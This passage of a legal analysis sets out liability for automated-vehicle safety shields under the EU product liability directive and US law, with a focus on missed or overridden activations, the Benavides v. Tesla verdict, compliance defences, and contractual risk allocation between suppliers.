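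If the pedestrian had gone to trial, she would have had a strong design-defect claim. She could have argued that the vehicle should have stayed where it had already stopped, a reasonable alternative that needed no new technology. Under the EU directive, she would not have had to propose an alternative, only to show that people are entitled to expect a vehicle not to start moving while someone is underneath it.

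The vehicle maker is the main defendant in such cases because it decides how the backup, brakes and steering work together. A shield supplier that delivered only the monitor and switch can argue that both worked correctly. If it also supplied the backup policy, it is liable for a defect in that policy. The supplier of the learned controller may be liable because its controller caused the override to activate, but it can reply that a proper backup would have prevented the injury. In Germany, this dispute between the companies does not affect the injured person's claim against the vehicle's keeper.

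Suppose the shuttle stops correctly but loses its connection while waiting for a remote operator to release it, and stays in a dangerous place until a van hits it. Under the recitals, internet access itself falls outside the directive, but a product which "fails to maintain safety" after losing its connection could be defective. The specified safe state therefore has to work without the operator. A digital service that the vehicle needs for one of its functions, such as a feed of traffic data, can count as a component, but no court has decided whether remote assistance by a person does.

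Liability is harder to decide when the override saves one person and injures another, as when the shuttle brakes for a child and throws a standing passenger to the floor. Many courts are lenient with human drivers who choose badly in a sudden emergency, but engineers choose a backup policy months in advance. That is a good reason to deny the developer the same leniency, though it is also a reason to give the developer credit for a documented comparison of the alternatives, which no driver has time to make. No court has decided how this emergency rule applies to a backup policy.

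### The override never came

When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", the directive requires a court to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A missed activation is such a failure if the shield is sold as a separate product. The rule may weigh more heavily on the shield supplier than on the vehicle maker, because a shuttle's purpose is to carry people.

The risk budget allows the shuttle's shield to miss 9 demands in a million. Courts judge whether a product is defective by the safety that people may expect, not by the developer's target, so staying within the budget does not settle the question. The developer will argue that a miss within the budget is the expected performance of a good product, while the injured person will argue that nobody expects a shuttle to drive into them in daylight. No court has decided whether a miss within an approved budget can be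 a defect.

European case law also gives claimants a way to use statistics. In the 2015 Boston Scientific case, summarised on Mondaq, the EU Court of Justice held that an implanted heart device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an abnormally high failure rate, even without proof that the particular device was faulty. If tests showed that a shield version missed 900 demands in a million instead of 9, a claimant could argue that every vehicle running it was defective. No court has extended the ruling to driving software, and the potential harm from a failed heart implant was unusually serious.

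A company escapes liability if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. The defence seems weak for a missed pedestrian, because engineers have known for years that neural networks overlook people in unfamiliar conditions. The test covers knowledge that becomes available for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control. A developer who learns after the sale that its detector misses wheelchairs at night must therefore respond, and it remains liable for harm caused by failing to supply a safety update.

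A manufacturer may also be sued because a vehicle lacks a shield. In *Varela v. FCA US* (2022), relatives of a four-year-old girl killed in a rear-end crash argued that the striking Jeep was defective because automatic emergency braking was only an optional extra. The manufacturer replied that NHTSA had deliberately chosen not to require the system. The Arizona Supreme Court let the case go ahead without deciding whether the Jeep was defective. It held that NHTSA's decision not to write a rule did not displace state law.

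Uber had suppressed the braking that should have activated in the 2018 Tempe crash. It settled with members of the victim's family within weeks. In 2019 the prosecutor of another Arizona county, who took the case on referral, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Tempe's county prosecutor charged the human operator in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber had made her the backup, so she bore the criminal consequences of a design in which the backup was unlikely to work. Britain's immunity for users would not have protected her automatically, because she was supervising a test vehicle rather than using an authorised system.

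### A person switched it off or overruled it

Tesla's usual strategy in court is to blame the driver, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. This worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. The driver in that case had been drinking. The strategy was less successful in *Benavides v. Tesla*, in which the injured people were bystanders.

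On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it while keeping his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic braking. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal (2026)). According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

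The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: the car let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not suited to, had no camera to check that the driver was watching, and did not brake for hazards outside its lane. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Tesla owes $19.5 million to the estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had reportedly refused to settle for $60 million.

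Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. According to Electrek (2026), Tesla maintains that a pretrial agreement limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages is $42.6 million, so its total under that limit would be about $170 million. The appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and Electrek gives its docket number as 26-10858. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as pending.

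The Chamber and three other business associations, supporting Tesla, argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash and that ordinary buyers did not expect a car to brake while they were pressing the accelerator. They add that a system which brakes for objects outside the lane would brake more often for phantom threats. The point about phantom braking is sound, but it applies to only one of the alleged defects. A camera that watches the driver causes no phantom braking. Such cameras were uncommon in 2019, but General Motors had sold a system with one, restricted to mapped motorways, since 2017. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the punitive award, on the ground that Tesla did nothing reprehensible.

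The case suggests that a shield's developer may still be liable when a person overrules the shield. If people predictably overrule it by accident, a court may ask why the design made that so easy. But one jury's verdict does not bind other courts, and no appeals court has yet decided this question.

A European court would probably divide the loss differently. The directive does not let a manufacturer reduce its liability because a third party contributed, so bystanders could claim all their compensation from the manufacturer, which would then have to seek a contribution from the driver. The manufacturer might have a better defence on the braking itself, since UN Regulation No. 171 requires that drivers can always override a Level 2 system. But the regulation does not stop the manufacturer from monitoring the driver more closely. The driver would also be liable for negligence, and in Germany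 the vehicle's keeper would be liable even without fault.

Fleet operators can switch off a shield too, as Uber did with Volvo's emergency braking. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. The original manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the vehicle. A technical supervisor who orders a stopped shuttle to move despite a warning is liable for negligence, while the keeper's liability stays the same.

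### Whether compliance with a standard is a defence

Following ISO 26262 and obtaining type approval generally do not settle whether a developer is liable. The directive excuses a company only if the legal requirements themselves caused the defect. Following ISO 26262 cannot meet that condition because the standard is voluntary, and a type approval does not meet it if it only permits the design without requiring it.

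A maker might have a defence where a rule left it no choice. For example, UN Regulation No. 157 normally requires the system to wait ten seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre. No court has decided a case in which someone was hurt because the car did not stop during that wait, but the maker could cite the rule. Because the regulation also requires the system to keep driving safely and to brake in an emergency, the maker would have to show that doing so could not have prevented the injury.

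A product is presumed defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement that protects against the harm in question, but it is not presumed safe because it meets that requirement.

Under US federal law, complying with a vehicle safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law. Florida presumes that a product is not defective if it complied with relevant government safety rules, but the claimant can rebut this. Federal rules can also displace a state claim that conflicts with them. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim over a missing airbag because the regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a claim over a type of seat belt because preserving the manufacturer's choice was not an important aim of that rule. Once the US emergency-braking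 standard takes effect, a manufacturer could argue that the standard forces cars to brake early and so displaces some claims over needless braking, but no court has decided this.

Compliance is still useful evidence of reasonable care in a negligence case, and the US Chamber argues that in Florida it rules out punitive damages, a question now before the appeals court. But both sides can use a safety case. The injured person's lawyer will quote the sentence in which the company accepted 9 misses in a million. The company is in a better position if the next sentence explains why a higher threshold, with more needless braking, would have hurt more people, and if nobody in the company set the figure by comparing the price of a better sensor with the cost of settlements.

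### Whether each override proves a defect in the controller

Claimants' lawyers who obtain a vehicle's log can plausibly argue that every override it records is an admission that the controller was dangerous, because a shield exists to correct dangerous actions the controller proposes.

The argument would treat too many activations as evidence of a defect. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles creates about 100 demands a day, or 36,500 a year, and nearly all of them end with nobody hurt. Many other overrides, such as a barrier function's early braking, are not demands, and a needless activation is an error in the shield, not the controller. More fundamentally, the legal test is whether the *product* was unsafe. For the injured person, the product is the shuttle, and a shuttle whose shield reliably corrects its controller may be as safe as anyone can expect.

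The answer could differ if one company sells the controller as a separate component. The supplier may promise in its contract at most one demand per 100 hours. Under the directive, however, a component is defective only if it is unsafe, so breaking that promise does not by itself make the controller defective. The supplier also has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the vehicle maker's instructions. This defence looks strong if the vehicle maker planned from the start to use an imperfect controller behind a shield. No court has decided whether a controller designed to work behind a shield can be defective solely because of its overrides.

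A pattern of overrides is stronger evidence than a single log entry. Suppose the log records 40 overrides at the same junction in a month, and the 41st time the shield fails to detect a cyclist. The entries show that the operator had reason to know of the danger, which supports a claim of negligence and, in the United States, possibly punitive damages. Recording less does not protect a developer, because missing records make it harder to rebut a presumption. Withholding existing records can also create a presumption.

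Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better version or update appeared later, and US federal courts do not admit a repair made after an accident as proof of an earlier defect. Under these rules, a developer can retrain the controller after a crash without conceding that the earlier version was defective.

### Dividing the risk by contract

Companies cannot contract out of their liability to the injured person under the directive, but they can agree on who bears the loss afterwards. Ordinary supply contracts do this with indemnities, which are promises to reimburse another company's losses, usually up to a maximum. A contract for a shield also has to cover cases where one company's update raises another company's costs.

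At the shuttle's risk budget of one serious accident in 10 million hours, the fleet's 3.65 million hours a year lead to an expected 0.365 accidents. If an average accident costs €3 million (an invented figure), the expected cost is €1.1 million a year. In the earlier retraining example, the accident rate rises to 9.1 in 10 million hours and the expected cost to about €10 million a year, although the shield has not changed. A supplier who promised to pay for every missed demand, at a price based on the old rate, would lose heavily because of the vehicle maker's decision to retrain.

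A sensible contract therefore ties each promise to what that company controls. The terms below are illustrative.

| What the investigation finds | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The shield missed a demand of an agreed kind, and the demand rate was within its limit | The shield supplier, up to a maximum |
| The controller created more than one demand per 100 hours | The company that trained or released that version |
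| The vehicle maker had changed the threshold, the sensors or the brakes | The vehicle maker |
| The operator had skipped the daily test of the backup | The operator |
| Nobody can establish the cause | A split agreed in advance, such as half for the vehicle maker and a quarter for each supplier |

The companies may use the last row most, because a learned controller's behaviour is hard to reproduce. To keep such cases rare, the contract should give every party access to the same log, specify the software versions its promises cover, and require notice before each retraining. It should also state who may change the threshold. If the shield supplier recommends 1.10 m and the vehicle maker orders 0.75 m to please passengers, the supplier needs that order in writing, because it must prove the order to use the directive's defence for component makers.

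A vehicle maker may agree by contract to waive its right of recourse against a supplier of defective software if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise, broadly one with fewer than 50 staff, when it placed the software on the market. The waiver applies even if the software was the sole cause of the damage. This makes it easier for a start-up to sell a shield, but it leaves the vehicle maker with the whole loss, so the maker should check its own insurance before it signs. Even without a waiver, an indemnity from a company with few assets may be worth very little after a serious accident, so the contract should require the supplier to hold enough insurance to honour it.
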